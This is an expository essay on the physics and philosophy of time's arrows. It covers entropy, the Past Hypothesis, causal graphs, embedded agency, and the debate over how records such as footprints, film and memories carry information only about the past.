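# Why embedded agents can record the past but only influence the future

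## Two asymmetries and the time-symmetric laws behind them

An embedded agent is made of the same kind of matter as its surroundings and obeys the same physical laws. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents. Such an agent has memories, documents and other traces of the past, but nothing comparable for the future. Its actions can affect the future but not the past. In the 3:16 AM interview *descrying the world of physics*, the philosopher Barry Loewer lists both facts, alongside melting ice and human ageing, as examples of how nearly all large-scale processes happen in only one direction in time.

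The first fact still allows people to know some things about the future. An astronomer can date an eclipse a century away, but only by calculating how the sun, moon and earth will move. Learning from a footprint that someone walked past requires no calculation of what the walker has done since. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2024) defines a record as a system that encodes the state of another system at another time, whatever the dynamics of that other system. Fossils, impact craters and photographs all qualify. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) likewise describes knowledge of the past as different in kind from knowledge of the future, not merely more detailed.

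Influence also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday usage. It is the dependence of an event on what an agent does, where the agent could use that dependence to bring the event about. As Ebtekar and Hutter put it, people plan their retirement and not their childhood. A woman who carries an umbrella this morning gives her neighbours good evidence that last night's forecast was for rain, but she cannot use the umbrella to change the forecast.

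### Laws that run both ways

A ball rolling across a flat floor warms up slightly as it slows to a stop. A film of this played backwards shows a ball at rest that starts to move by itself while cooling. Nobody has seen that happen, yet Newton's laws permit it, as Loewer notes in *Counterfactuals and the second law*. He calls laws temporally symmetric if, for every sequence of fundamental events they allow, they also allow a reversed sequence.

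Newton's laws are time-symmetric as long as the forces depend only on where the particles are. The forces on a particle determine its acceleration, and running time backwards reverses every velocity but leaves every acceleration unchanged, so the reversed motion satisfies the same equation. If someone could reverse the velocity of every particle in the ball and the floor, the particles would retrace their paths.

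Like Newton's mechanics, relativistic mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics without measurement are reversible, according to *Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature*, whereas thermodynamics and the theory of diffusion have a direction in time. The only known exceptions among fundamental processes are some weak interactions between particles. These violate time symmetry but do not appear to be responsible for the one-way behaviour of heat, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*. Physicists widely believe that even these interactions obey a broader symmetry, CPT, which reverses time while also exchanging matter with antimatter and left with right.

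If the laws are deterministic as well as time-symmetric, the exact state of the world at any one moment fixes everything that happens before and after it. Nothing at this level of description favours records of the past over records of the future, or limits the effects of actions to the future.

### Counting arrangements

The usual way to get a direction out of such laws starts with ignoring detail. Take a box with 100 gas molecules in it and note, for each molecule, only whether it is in the left or the right half. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. The arithmetic is the same as for tossing 100 coins, which OpenStax's *Statistical Interpretation of Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* works through:

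| Molecules on the left | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 99 | 100 |
| 75 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

If every arrangement of 100 gas molecules is equally likely, the chance of finding between 40 and 60 of them on the left is 96 per cent. One cubic centimetre of gas at ordinary pressure and 0°C has about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules, and with that many, nearly even arrangements outnumber the others by so much that a visibly uneven spread practically never occurs.

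The exact state of a system is its microstate. In classical physics, that means three coordinates of position and three of momentum for every particle, so 600 numbers for this box. The list of lefts and rights is a simplified substitute that makes the counting easy. A macrostate is a set of microstates that look the same at some chosen level of detail, such as all those with 75 molecules on the left. Coarse-graining means grouping microstates in this way and then following only the groups. Somebody has to choose the level of detail, and Chen (2020), in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, stresses that the boundaries between macrostates stay vague until one fixes things like the size of the cells used to divide space.

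Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates in a macrostate and k is a constant that sets the units. With all the molecules on the left, W is 1 and the entropy is zero; with an even split, the entropy is about 67k. (In a real gas, positions and momenta vary continuously, so a volume in the space of microstates replaces the number W.) In information theory, Claude Shannon's entropy, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution in bits. The two entropies agree, apart from the units, when all the microstates in a macrostate are equally probable. In that case, someone who knows only that the molecules are evenly split would need about 96 more bits to learn which ones are on each side.

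On Boltzmann's account, entropy rises without any force driving it up. Molecules that start out crowded on the left move around, and in nearly all the arrangements they could reach, they are spread almost evenly. Some microstates lead to more crowding, but they are a tiny fraction of the total.

### The reversibility objection and the Past Hypothesis

Suppose that at noon 75 molecules are on the left and 25 on the right, and that nobody knows anything else about the box. Almost all the microstates that fit this description lead to a more even split a little later. Flipping the velocity of every molecule in each of these microstates moves no molecule to the other side, so the flipped microstates make up the same set, and almost all of them lead to a more even split too. But the future of a flipped microstate is the past of the original one, played in reverse, so the split was almost certainly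 more even a little *before* noon as well.

Johann Loschmidt raised an early version of this objection in the 1870s, against an earlier attempt by Boltzmann to prove that entropy must always increase. The objection shows that the counting argument leads to a false retrodiction (an inference from the present to the past). The argument implies that a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water most probably formed by itself out of water at a uniform temperature. Chen, following the physicist Sheldon Goldstein, therefore splits the problem in two. Counting answers the "easy part", why entropy should be higher later, but gives the wrong answer to the "hard part", why it was lower earlier.

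The counting argument that casts doubt on the ice cube's past also casts doubt on records. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) points out that if someone remembers an ice cream being more frozen, the argument makes it very unlikely that it was, and the same goes for every other memory. The extreme case is a "Boltzmann brain", a brain that forms by chance out of a gas in equilibrium, with memories of a life it never had.

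The obvious fix for the box is to add the information that all 100 molecules were behind a partition on the left at one minute to noon, and that someone then removed the partition. Almost no microstate with a 75–25 split at noon has that history. The few that do are very unusual in their past, though one can expect them to behave normally from noon onwards. Loewer considers the equivalent fix for the ice cube, which is to specify that the glass once contained a larger cube in warmer water. He objects that this gives wrong predictions, or none, about anything earlier still. Avoiding this problem altogether requires an assumption about the beginning of the universe.

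That assumption is the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named the hypothesis, which is based on an idea of Boltzmann's. Given this hypothesis, Boltzmann's counting applies only toward the future, because nothing comes before the initial state. Loewer argues that the word "past" doesn't make this explanation of the difference between past and future circular, because the hypothesis only requires low entropy at one end of history. In his view, calling that end "the past" has to be justified by showing that the other differences between past and future line up with it.

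Albert and Loewer combine three things into a single package:

- the dynamical laws;
- the Past Hypothesis;
- a uniform probability distribution over all the microstates compatible with that first macrostate.

Albert and Loewer call the package the Mentaculus, after the notebook in which a character in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man* draws a probability map of the universe. The package assigns a probability to any physical proposition B given any other proposition A. This probability is the share of the initial microstates satisfying the Past Hypothesis and leading to A that also lead to B. For example, given an ice cube in warm water now, the ice cube will almost certainly be smaller in ten minutes and was almost certainly larger ten minutes ago. Albert and Loewer argue that the Mentaculus also accounts for records and for influence, but both claims are contested.

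The Past Hypothesis also has critics. John Earman thinks it is too ill-defined in general relativity even to be false. Eric Winsberg asks why low entropy in the universe as a whole should make any particular glass of water behave as thermodynamics predicts. Loewer counts the hypothesis among the laws of nature, and Chen defends it as a candidate for one, but *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) responds that calling it a law achieves less the more we rely on future physics to specify the initial state.

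*Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) raises a different worry. It treats the entropy of the universe as a random process that is symmetric in time, and shows that what one infers about entropy at other times depends on which moment's entropy one takes as given. If one takes only the present entropy as given, the present is most likely a chance dip, with higher entropy both before and after. The second law of thermodynamics follows if one instead takes a low entropy at the Big Bang as given. The mathematics of the process does not favour either choice. Simply appealing to the evidence for a low-entropy beginning does not settle the matter, because that evidence consists of records, and whether to trust records is part of what is at issue. The paper does not conclude that the Past Hypothesis is false, but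 its result makes it hard to claim that physicists can infer the hypothesis from present data without assuming anything about the past.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Entropy alone does not explain influence, because saying what an action changes requires a notion of cause, and the fundamental equations contain none. They relate the whole state of a system at one time to its whole state at another, without singling out one part as the cause of another. Bertrand Russell concluded in 1913 that the law of causality was "a relic of a bygone age". Sciences that study only parts of the world have kept using causes, and since the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl has given causation a precise mathematical form.

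A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects, and without loops. Let smoking have an arrow to bad breath and another to cancer, with no arrow between the last two. The probability of any combination is then a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(smoking, breath, cancer) = P(smoking) × P(breath | smoking) × P(cancer | smoking)

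In a hypothetical population, for example, half the people smoke. Bad breath affects 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers, and cancer affects 10 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers. A doctor who knows only about a patient's breath should put the risk of cancer at 8.2 per cent if it is bad and 2.8 per cent if it is not. Once she learns that the patient smokes, the risk is 10 per cent either way. Smoking *screens off* breath from cancer, which means that once she knows whether a patient smokes, the patient's breath provides no further information about cancer.

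Mutual information measures such connections as the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). In this population, breath provides about 0.28 bits of information about smoking and 0.01 bits about cancer. If we already know a person's smoking habits, their breath provides no further information about cancer.

To predict what would happen if someone acted, we also need Pearl's notion of an intervention, written do(X = x). An intervention sets a variable from outside, cuts the arrows leading into that variable and leaves all the other factors unchanged. Giving everyone an effective mint, do(breath = fresh), leaves the cancer rate at 5.5 per cent, whereas stopping everyone from smoking lowers it to 1 per cent. The mint also doesn't change who smokes, even though breath is decent evidence of who does. An intervention changes only what lies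 downstream of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that interventions have no essential connection with human action, so the outside cause need not be a person.

The probabilities alone do not determine which way the arrows point. A graph in which bad breath causes smoking, and smoking causes cancer, fits the same probabilities equally well, but it implies that mints would prevent cancer. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore distinguish a Bayesian network, which only describes probabilities, from a causal network, which also predicts the results of interventions. A large part of the puzzle about influence is where this extra information comes from in a world with time-symmetric laws.

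### Agents inside the world

To use the do operator, we assume that a variable can be set from outside the system. This assumption is harmless for a doctor studying patients, but it is less clear what setting a variable from outside means for an agent that is part of the system it wants to change.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy acts in real life. She is smaller than the world she has to model, has no sharply defined inputs and outputs, can reason about and change herself, and is made of parts like those around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning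 agent, which is uncomputable even though the environments it deals with are computable.

For Emmy, which action she takes is one more fact about the environment, and this causes a problem once she knows herself well. Suppose she can choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, and is already certain that she will take the five. To work out what she could expect given that she takes the ten, she has to condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing by zero. An intervention avoids the division by replacing the usual causes of her choice instead of conditioning on the result. But then she is reasoning about a world in which her brain does not produce her action in the ordinary way. Demski and Garrabrant regard the right treatment of such counterfactuals as an open problem.

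The dualistic picture also hides the two asymmetries. AIXI's definition makes each action a function of earlier observations and each observation a function of earlier actions, so such an agent remembers the past and influences the future. No definition guarantees this for an embedded agent. Its memory is a physical system whose present state matches something earlier, its deliberation is a process in a brain or a processor, and its action is an event with its own causes. All of these follow laws that work equally well in reverse.

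## A footprint on a beach: inferring the past from traces

Anyone who sees a line of footprints across an otherwise smooth beach will conclude that somebody walked there. In *Time and Chance* (2000), the starting point for much of the recent debate about records, Albert distinguishes this inference from calculations like an astronomer's. As Wolpert and Kipper summarise his terms, a *prediction* starts from large-scale information about the present and runs the laws of motion forwards, and a *retrodiction* runs them backwards. Reading a record is a way of learning about another time without either calculation.

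The person on the beach assumes that the sand was smooth at some earlier time, sees dents in it now, and infers that something made them in between. In *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis*, Stradis quotes Albert's description of this as inference "from two times to a third which lies in between them". Albert calls the earlier condition of the sand its *ready state*. The assumption that the sand was smooth matters because dents that had been there all along would be no evidence of a recent visitor. Retrodiction alone would get the footprints wrong, as it does the half-melted ice cube, because it implies that the dents most probably formed by chance.

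This scheme applies equally to the past and the future. Huggett (2014), in *Reading the Past in the Present*, points out that the ready state can have higher or lower entropy than the record, and can even come after it. Someone who knew what the sand will look like tomorrow evening could compare it with the sand today and infer that a walker will come by. Nobody has that kind of knowledge, so we need to explain why we know ready states only in the past.

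### The regress of ready states

Albert answers that we have records of the ready states too. In Stradis's version of the example, the person on the beach has a Polaroid photograph of the smooth sand. But the photograph is reliable only if its paper was blank before it went into the camera, so she also needs a record of the blank paper, and that record needs its own ready state. This creates a chain in which each ready state has to be earlier in time than the last. Albert concludes that the chain must end in something we can assume without a record, "the mother (as it were) of all ready conditions", and that this can only be the initial macrostate of the universe.

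The search for an ever earlier low-entropy state stops in the same place, because the Past Hypothesis assumes a moment that has no past, according to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008).

Many critics have noted that people could read footprints long before anyone had heard of the Big Bang. Albert thinks that natural selection and experience have given people a rough, mostly unconscious familiarity with the consequences of the Past Hypothesis. He never meant that they reason from the hypothesis itself. On Stradis's reading, organisms have picked up how often various things happen. Bees, for instance, respond to scents as signs of flowers.

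Albert imagines a man who finds a half-melted block of ice in a warm room and wonders what it looked like ten minutes ago. The man has seen quarter-melted and three-quarters-melted blocks about equally often, and he knows that ice almost never refreezes in a warm room. Suppose a quarter-melted block has a one in five chance of being half-melted ten minutes later, and a three-quarters-melted block has a one in a billion chance. Between these two possibilities, the odds are 200 million to one that the block was less melted before. The man can work this out without any physics. But if Albert is right, the man can rely on these frequencies only because the universe started with low entropy.

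This explains how people could use records without knowing any cosmology. It doesn't yet explain why a low-entropy beginning 13 billion years ago should make it likely that a particular beach was smooth this morning.

### Do histories branch more towards the future?

Loewer considers whole histories of the universe, described as sequences of macrostates. He argues that, given the present macrostate and the Past Hypothesis, a few past histories have nearly all the probability, while many different futures have a substantial share. For example, there is little doubt about whether it rained yesterday, but it may or may not rain tomorrow. He says this is because every history has to start in the same tiny macrostate, and no comparable condition applies to how histories end.

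Mathias Frisch objected that the future of a simple gas is easier to infer than its past. If a gas has partly spread through a box, it will almost certainly end up evenly spread, but it could have started in any corner. One reply is that the Past Hypothesis specifies one *particular* low-entropy macrostate. If we know that the gas started behind a partition on the left, we no longer have to ask which corner it started in.

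Stradis accepts that reply but finds another gap. The possible microscopic histories do get closer together as we follow them back towards the Big Bang, but the macrostates they pass through also get smaller, so even a tight bundle of histories can pass through many different macrostates. Towards the future, the histories spread out, but the macrostates get larger. Since these effects work against each other, a small starting point does not by itself show that there is less branching towards the past.

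Loewer sometimes explains the branching differently, by saying that the present contains many traces of past events and few of future ones. Stradis thinks this is circular, because those traces are records. Albert and Loewer use the branching to show that the Past Hypothesis can end the regress, and they use the end of the regress to explain records, so they cannot also use records to explain the branching. Stradis agrees that histories branch more towards the future, but he thinks that records explain this and not the reverse.

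Wolpert and Kipper also object that in Albert's and Loewer's examples, such as melting ice, entropy is rising in the thing we want to know about. The entropy of a weather system stays roughly constant, because it takes in energy from the sun and gives off heat. Yet we can know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now. The same is true of most things on Earth that people have records of.

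Wolpert and Kipper look instead at how the ready state comes about. On a beach, the tide produces it by turning almost any pattern in the sand into the same flat surface, so someone who knows that the tide came in last night doesn't need a Polaroid to know that the sand was smooth. This smoothing reduces the uncertainty about the pattern while increasing the total entropy of beach and water, so it depends on the second law of thermodynamics. They treat the beach as one of three types of memory, and they think it is the only type limited to the past.

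### One walker, two traces

Another explanation, which does not start from entropy, goes back to Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). Imagine a long beach divided into stretches, where a walker has been on one stretch in ten. Where a walker has been, there are footprints 80 per cent of the time and a towel 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Where no walker has been, each turns up 1 per cent of the time, again independently.

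Footprints and towels then occur together on 2.4 per cent of stretches, seven times as often as they would if they were unrelated. The walker screens off the towel from the footprints, meaning that once we know whether someone walked there, finding a towel doesn't change the probability of footprints. Footprints alone make it 90 per cent likely that someone walked there, and a towel as well raises that to 99.6 per cent.

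Reichenbach noticed that correlated events usually have an earlier common cause that screens them off from each other, but no later common effect that does the same. This is called the *fork asymmetry*. A walker and damp sand together make a footprint likely, but they need not be correlated beforehand, so they are not traces of the future footprint.

Stradis proposes that the fork asymmetry explains records directly. The asymmetry applies even to a single footprint, because one foot is the common cause of the coordinated movement of thousands of grains of sand. His account also covers cases that a ready state alone does not explain. John Earman asked how we can infer a human being from foot-shaped dents rather than a spaceship with foot-shaped landing gear. Experience of what usually goes with such dents helps to decide between them, but knowing that the sand was smooth beforehand does not.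 A new photograph can also show an ancient supernova, even though the camera only has to be ready before the light arrives, long after the explosion.

Ready states still matter, but on this view we don't need to assume them separately. If footprints are correlated with walkers, the sand was probably smooth before the walker came.

Stradis also sketches where the forks come from. Let A be the footprint, B the towel and C the walker. Under deterministic laws, a footprint appears exactly when a walker comes by in suitable conditions X (such as soft sand), or when some misleading cause Y produces one without a walker. The same holds for the towel, with its own conditions and misleading causes:

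A ⇔ (C and X₁) or Y₁

B ⇔ (C and X₂) or Y₂

C appears in both lines, which is why A and B are correlated. Once we know whether C happened, only the Xs and Ys can still vary. If the Xs and Ys for the footprint are independent of those for the towel, then A and B are independent given C.

The Xs and Ys correspond to intricate microscopic arrangements in the early universe. Footprints and towels could match without a common cause only if these arrangements were coordinated from the start. Stradis argues that such coordination is extremely improbable under a uniform probability distribution over the initial microstates, but the argument is one of plausibility, not a calculation. The forks open towards the future because we assume independence at the beginning of the universe. With time-symmetric laws, assuming independence at the end instead would produce forks that open towards the past.

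Stradis still needs the Past Hypothesis, because without it the dents would most probably be a chance fluctuation. He disagrees with Albert and Loewer about how the initial state gives rise to records. He explains this by forks rather than by the branching of histories, as they do, although Albert also suspects that forks play some role.

### What a memory adds

Huggett's objection concerns things people simply remember. He adapts Albert's example of an ice cube that falls through a board of pins and lands at random in one of several beakers. One person watches alone in a sealed room. After the ice has melted and evaporated, no large-scale trace of where it landed remains, but she remembers. Albert allows for this by including whatever she can learn about her own brain by introspection in the evidence.

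To see whether this is enough, Huggett considers a simple robot, based on a design by the physicist James Hartle, that stores what it sees in a row of registers. If a register contains an exclamation mark, the robot answers "yes" when asked whether it has just seen one. Its program treats the mark as a sighting without working out what must have happened to a register that used to be empty, so the robot does not face Albert's regress.

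But it answers correctly only if the register was empty at the start. If someone had already put a mark there, the robot would still say "yes" without having seen anything. Even the robot's exact present microstate may not be enough to tell which happened, because the robot is not isolated and its past depends on what reached it from outside. Huggett thinks the Past Hypothesis can't settle the question either, since it describes only the large-scale state of the universe in the very distant past. He concludes that the robot can know things that the Mentaculus does not make probable, and that the same may well be true of people.

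Albert replies that, according to the Mentaculus, any such robot or animal is very probably a direct or indirect product of natural selection, which favours reliable memories. Huggett answers that some memory systems are unreliable and that selection does not always eliminate them. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and only gives a reason to ask for a more detailed version of Albert's reply.

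For footprints, Huggett thinks memory and generalisation are enough to stop the regress. People learn that beaches are smooth when the tide goes out and that fresh snow has no marks. He observes that things of one kind tend to start out alike and end up different. Acorns, for example, are all much the same, but some become oaks and others rot or get eaten. He leaves open why this is so, and the tide and the forks are both possible answers.

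Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Psychological Arrow of Time*, argue that the Past Hypothesis is neither sufficient nor necessary to explain people's sense of past and future. It is not sufficient because the total entropy of the universe can rise without rising in a given part of it, such as a beach or a brain. Albert and Loewer also have to assume that our universe is typical, with most of its parts following the general trend. The evidence for this assumption is that the parts we have observed follow the trend, so Hemmo and Shenker object that it cannot also explain those observations.

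They also find it implausible that the first macrostate of the universe could serve as a ready state for today's records, because we would have to know it in much more detail than cosmology provides. Albert can again appeal to evolution, since organisms need to be familiar only with the statistical consequences of the initial state. An anonymous reviewer of their paper similarly suggested that brains evolved to keep track of the order of events around them. Hemmo and Shenker respond that this leaves open which physical property the brain is tracking. The appeal to evolution also doesn't answer their point about typicality.

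Their own proposal reverses the usual order of explanation. Some asymmetry in the brain, perhaps unrelated to entropy, makes time feel as if it has a direction, and people call the low-entropy end of history "the past" because it lies on the side that feels past. This might explain the feeling, but it is less clear how it could explain footprints and craters, which are outside the brain and yet record the same side of time as our memories do.

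### Can the records be trusted?

Most of these accounts rely on low entropy in the past, and the evidence for that consists of records. In the 1890s Boltzmann considered whether the world around us might be a chance fluctuation in a much older universe otherwise in equilibrium. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, recounts the problem with this idea. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so observers in such a universe should expect to find only as much order as their own existence requires, as Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931. A lone brain with a false memory of a beach is a far smaller fluctuation than a real beach with a walker on it.

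The worry has come back because the universe may last an extremely long time and end up as something like a thin, cold gas in equilibrium. Carroll roughly estimates that brains would form there at a rate of exp(−10⁶⁶), where exp(x) means e to the power x. There would be practically no Boltzmann brains if the universe lasted only as long as it has so far, but about exp(10¹²²) of them if it lasted exp(10¹²²) seconds. On a generous estimate, there would be at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. Carroll calls a theory with this result "cognitively unstable", because anyone who believed it would have to distrust the observations that supported it.

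Assuming a low-entropy beginning does not easily remove the difficulty. The usual argument for the second law takes only the early state as given and shows that entropy probably rises afterwards. But we also know something about the present, and *Boltzmann Bridges* (Scharnhorst, Wolpert and Rovelli, 2024) argues that we should take account of everything we know. Wolpert and Kipper had already identified this gap. When a time-symmetric random process has fixed values at two times, the most likely path between them can rise above both. Mathematicians call such a process a Brownian bridge, and a Boltzmann bridge is the equivalent for entropy.

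Kazemian, Farhani and Javanmard (2026), in *Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges*, set out the calculation. The probability of an intermediate state x, given a start and an end, is

P(x | start, end) = P(x | start) × P(end | x) / P(end | start)

They apply this to a gas in a box with two halves, where each molecule has a fixed chance of changing sides at every step. Suppose that there are 100 molecules, that the chance is 10 per cent, that all of them start on the left, and that 25 are on the right at noon. The formula gives these average numbers on the right:

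| Time | If they started 3 steps before noon | If they started 50 steps before noon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps before noon | 0 | 37 |
| 2 steps before noon | 10 | 34 |
| 1 step before noon | 18 | 30 |
| Noon | 25 | 25 |

With the short history, the gas spreads out steadily, as the second law requires. In the long history, the molecules had time to reach an even split, so an uneven split at noon is most probably a recent chance fluctuation that arose as entropy fell just before noon. In this model, we can infer from a low-entropy start that entropy has been rising lately only if the gas has not yet reached equilibrium.

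Wolpert and Kipper expect the effect to be tiny in the actual universe, where the difference between early and present entropy is enormous. They think entropy in the recent past was at most slightly higher than the early state alone would lead us to expect, but they say nobody has done the calculation. Kazemian and colleagues extended the two-box gas to quantum mechanics. When each molecule had no properties except which half it was in, the entropy mostly oscillated. When they added many unobserved internal states, the results came closer to the classical bridge.

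Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, give another reply to the Boltzmann brain argument. The argument relies on the laws of physics, which physicists learned from records of experiments. If those records are reliable, we are not Boltzmann brains. If they aren't, we have no reason to believe the laws the argument relies on. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the argument to convicting a man based on one security video while ignoring a second one that clears him.

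Rovelli and Wolpert admit that this defeats only the standard version. Suppose that the fluctuation happened 500 years ago and that entropy has risen ever since. Records made since then would be reliable, so the hypothesis does not undermine itself, and no present data could confirm or refute it. Moving the date back to 13 billion years ago gives the Past Hypothesis. They prefer that date because it fits much cosmological data. They accept that the reasoning is circular, since we trust the second law because of records, which we trust because of the second law, but they don't mind as long as the whole picture is coherent and makes good predictions.

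A year later, Wolpert and colleagues, now including Scharnhorst, were more cautious and pointed out that showing an argument to be circular does not show that its conclusion is false. They also consider a hypothesis in which the fluctuation happened in the year 1000, so that last week's footprints still came from a walker but fossil footprints did not come from dinosaurs. Like the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the Past Hypothesis, it takes the entropy at a single moment as given and ignores other data. The case for the Past Hypothesis therefore has to rest on coherence and on the cosmological evidence.

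## Photographic film, computer memory and a particle counter: what makes something a record

Someone who finds footprints on a beach can assume the sand was smooth beforehand, without a separate record of it, because the tide flattens the beach. Wolpert and Kipper build a general mathematical account of memory around cases like this, in which a physical system is a memory if its present state carries information about the state of something else at another time. Flash drives, craters and brains all count, but an ice cube's shape doesn't count as a memory of its own earlier shape. If it did, a dense cloud of gas would also be a memory of the planet it will form.

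### A memory, a world and three times

Let M be the memory and W the world outside it. The present is t₀, the event of interest happens at t₁, and t₂ lies further from the present in the same direction. So t₂ is the earliest of the three times for a memory of the past and the latest for a memory of the future. Wolpert and Kipper use the same definitions in both cases to avoid assuming the asymmetry they want to explain. Two systems at three times give six random variables, M₀, M₁, M₂, W₀, W₁ and W₂, and each definition is a condition on their joint probabilities.

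What someone can learn from a memory often depends on what else they know. Imagine many computers, each with two memory cells, A and B, which independently hold 0 or 1 with equal probability. One computer in ten runs a program that swaps the contents of the cells at every step. Another one in ten swaps them and flips both bits, and the rest leave the cells alone. Someone who reads A without knowing which program is running learns nothing about what B will hold one step later, but someone who also knows that the program is a plain swap can predict B exactly.

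*Restricted mutual information* captures this difference. For two variables X and Y and a condition C, it is

I_C(X:Y) = Σ P(x, y | C) log₂ [P(x | y, C) / P(x | C)]

This is ordinary mutual information, calculated only over the cases in which C holds. The mutual information between A now and B one step later is zero over all the computers, but 1 bit over those that run the plain swap. The more familiar *conditional* mutual information averages over the cases where C holds and those where it fails. That would give only about 0.11 bits, because so few computers run the plain swap. Wolpert and Kipper use the restricted quantity because they are looking for conditions that are enough to make a memory work, however rarely they hold.

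They define three types of memory:

| Type | What the user has to know, besides reading the memory | What has to be large | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That the memory's present state is in a suitable set M* | I(W₁:M₀), restricted to m₀ in M* | Only Type 3 memories, as far as they know |
| 2 | That the present state of the world outside is in a suitable set W* | I(W₁:M₀), restricted to w₀ in W* | Computer memory |
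| 3 | That m₀ is in M*, from which it follows that the memory was in a known state m† at t₁ | I(W₁:M₀), restricted to m₀ in M* and m₁ = m† | Photographic film |

"Large" can mean close to the maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of states in M* or W, whichever has fewer.

### Why a computer's memory works in both directions

Suppose the swapping program is running and cell A holds a 1. One step from now, B will hold a 1, because the program is about to move it there. One step ago, B also held a 1, because A's present content came from B. Here M is cell A, W is the rest of the computer, and W* is the set of states in which this program is running. We could infer B's contents equally well from a 0 in A, and we don't need to know what A held at any other time.

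This works because the rest of the world hardly affects the computer, so the program and the contents of the cells determine what happens both forward and backward in time. Wolpert and Kipper also count climate predictions as Type 2, even though these start from incomplete observations and give only probabilities.

The drawback is that the user needs to know about everything that could affect the result. A cloud computing system with tens of thousands of servers can still be a Type 2 memory, but only because engineers have built in a huge amount of error correction. A beach has no error correction, but footprints don't need it, and Wolpert and Kipper suggest that this may be why memories like footprints can form without anyone designing them.

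Wolpert and Kipper argue that astronomical photographs are records of the past, even though astronomers use them to predict eclipses. The photographs are Type 3 memories of where the planets were shortly before each photograph was taken, and astronomers calculate the eclipse from those positions.

Ebtekar and Hutter don't count computer-type memories as records, because such memories work by simulating the other system. Wolpert and Kipper are more hesitant, equating Type 3 memories with records only if the definition of "record" includes having a ready state.

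### Why film records only the past

At t₂, before anyone has prepared a piece of film, its chemicals can be in any of a large set of states, M′. By t₁ the manufacturer has brought the film into its blank state, m†. The shutter then opens, light from the scene changes the film, and at t₀ someone looks at the photograph. M* is the set of all patterns the film might show, except those that suggest an accident, such as fogging from a light leak.

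Film is a Type 3 memory because it meets four conditions:

1. If the film was blank at t₁ and its present pattern is in M*, the pattern carries a lot of information about the scene.
2. If the present pattern is in M*, the film was almost certainly in M′ at t₂.
3. Whichever state in M′ the film was in at t₂, it was almost certainly blank at t₁.
4. Given the present pattern and the fact that the film was blank, its state at t₂ provides no further information about the scene.

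Someone holding the photograph can see only its present pattern, m₀. To find out what this pattern alone implies about the scene, we sum over everything the film might have been earlier:

P(w₁ | m₀) = Σ P(m₂ | m₀) × P(m₁ | m₂, m₀) × P(w₁ | m₀, m₁, m₂)

By condition 2, only states m₂ in M′ contribute noticeably to the sum. By condition 3, only m₁ = m† does. Condition 4 lets us drop m₂ from the last factor, which leaves

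P(w₁ | m₀) ≈ P(w₁ | m₀, m₁ = m†)

Learning that the film had been blank would therefore add almost nothing to what the photograph already shows. The information about the scene stays large when we restrict only the present pattern to M*, which is the definition of a Type 1 memory. Wolpert and Kipper prove that every Type 3 memory is also a Type 1 memory.

How much information a film provides about a scene depends on how likely the film was to be blank before exposure. Suppose a film has a single grain, which turns dark if light hits it, and the scene is bright half the time. If the film was certainly blank, the grain provides 1 bit of information about the scene. If accidents had already darkened 1 per cent of such films at random, it provides 0.96 bits. If they had darkened half, it provides only 0.31 bits.

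The direction of time comes from how real memories satisfy condition 3, since none of the four conditions refers to it. Preparing the film takes many possible states to a single one. Because the underlying laws are reversible, the differences between those states can't disappear and have to end up in something else, such as the chemicals used to treat the film. Wiping a flash drive is an even clearer example. It sets every bit to zero, which makes the entropy of the drive's contents as low as it can be but raises the entropy of the drive and the wiping electronics together. According to Wolpert and Kipper, the second law drives this process.

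We sometimes know the future state of a memory too. If I plan to wipe a flash drive tomorrow night, I know that it will contain only zeros afterwards. But I can't infer from its contents today what will happen tomorrow, because wiping produces zeros whatever was there before, so condition 1 fails. For a film to record tomorrow's party, it would have to show the guests today and become blank as light travelled from the film back to them. Wolpert and Kipper see no mechanism that could prepare such a memory, but have not proved that none exists.

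### Which entropy matters?

The four conditions do not depend on whether entropy is rising in the scene. Wolpert and Kipper therefore avoid a problem they see in Albert and Loewer's account, which has difficulty explaining records of things like the weather, whose entropy is not rising. The Earth as a whole is not gaining entropy either, and some scientists argue that its entropy has fallen over the last few hundred million years.

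Loewer sometimes limits the account to systems that are roughly isolated from their surroundings. Wolpert and Kipper reply that most of what people know about is not isolated, so the limited version leaves out most of what needs explaining. Their account can explain a photograph of clouds because it relies on the entropy produced in preparing the film, not on what happens to the clouds.

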